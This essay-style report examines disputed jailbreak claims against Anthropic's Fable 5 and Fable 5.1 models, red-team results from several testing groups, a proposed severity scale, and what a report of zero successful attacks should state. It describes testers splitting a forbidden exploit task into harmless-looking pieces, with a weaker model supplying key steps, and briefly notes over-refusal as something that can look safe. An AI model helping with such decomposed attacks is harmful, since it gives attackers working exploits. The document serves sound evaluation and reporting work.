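When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak. Within days, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced that he had broken the model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that somebody had bypassed its restriction on cyberattacks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak.

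On 12 June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone after the US government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible "narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

The bug-bounty programme 0DIN had tested Fable 5 before it went offline. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) explains that 0DIN runs every new model against its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks. On the first day, 11 worked on Fable 5. The counts for its predecessors Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 were 91 and 130.

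These counts suggest that Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak, but Hall does not give the size of the catalogue, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from the count of 11. The shutdown also cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum. 0DIN sells a scanner for finding such weaknesses, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise them.

Anthropic's statement and the later reports can all be true. A method that gets the model to answer a single forbidden question is a jailbreak, but not a universal one. The statement also covered only the people who attacked the model before its release, and many more could try afterwards.

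Claims about whether an attack worked can also concern different targets, such as the model or its filters. According to VPNCentral, Anthropic said it had found no evidence that anybody had bypassed its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. That can be true of its filters even if a jailbreaker has posted a reply that the model should have refused.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a way to grade cyber jailbreaks, from informational to critical. The grade depends on four things:

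- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker can find it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools counts as informational, however easily it gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's example is a model that finds Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. Finding it would have been serious in December 2021, before anybody else could, but would be harmless now because every scanner detects it.

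A scale like this could make such disputes clearer, but it also adds another way to report zero. In its September card, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That statement would still be true if somebody had found several jailbreaks one grade lower. The scale is also a draft by the company whose products it would grade.

Whether the tests of Fable 5.1 found a successful attack depends on how success is defined. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to build working exploits for known software flaws. It reported 11 possible breaks, but no universal jailbreak and no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

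Anthropic reviewed eleven test sessions and concluded that one was permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. Four of those ten sessions ended with a working exploit, after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. By Anthropic's definition, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but a reader who cares about what an attacker could achieve with both models would count four successes.

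Two other groups tested the model. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker failed on all 100 harmful questions it tried, which gives an upper bound of 3.0% on its success rate for such questions. It got useful answers to two of 100 questions that have both harmful and legitimate uses. Publishing all these results is more informative than stating that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

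### What a report of zero should state

A reader can judge a zero much better if the report includes:

- The number of attempts and of distinct goals, and how many attempts actually reached the target. Shaw's audit, in which a benchmark had counted 39 attacks that it never inserted, shows why the last number matters.
- An upper bound, the method used to calculate it, and what it assumes about repeated runs of the same goal. Kaur's work on design effects explains how to allow for those runs.
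- The exact definition of success, and any harmful help that fell short of it. Sharma and colleagues do this by reporting that some participants answered up to six of the ten questions.
- The model on which the attackers developed their attacks, whether they adapted them to the target, and how much time or money they had. Anthropic names its source model, and the broken defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues show why adaptation matters.
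- What stopped the attempts. Anthropic's separate counts for Fable 5.1 and the models that answered in its place are a good example.
- How many real successes the judge misses. Timm and colleagues publish this, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring it separately for each target.
- How often the target refuses matching harmless requests, as in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, and how often the same attacks work on an undefended model.
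- The versions, settings and dates of the test. The mislabelled runs that Gray Swan discovered show that even experienced testers can get the settings wrong.
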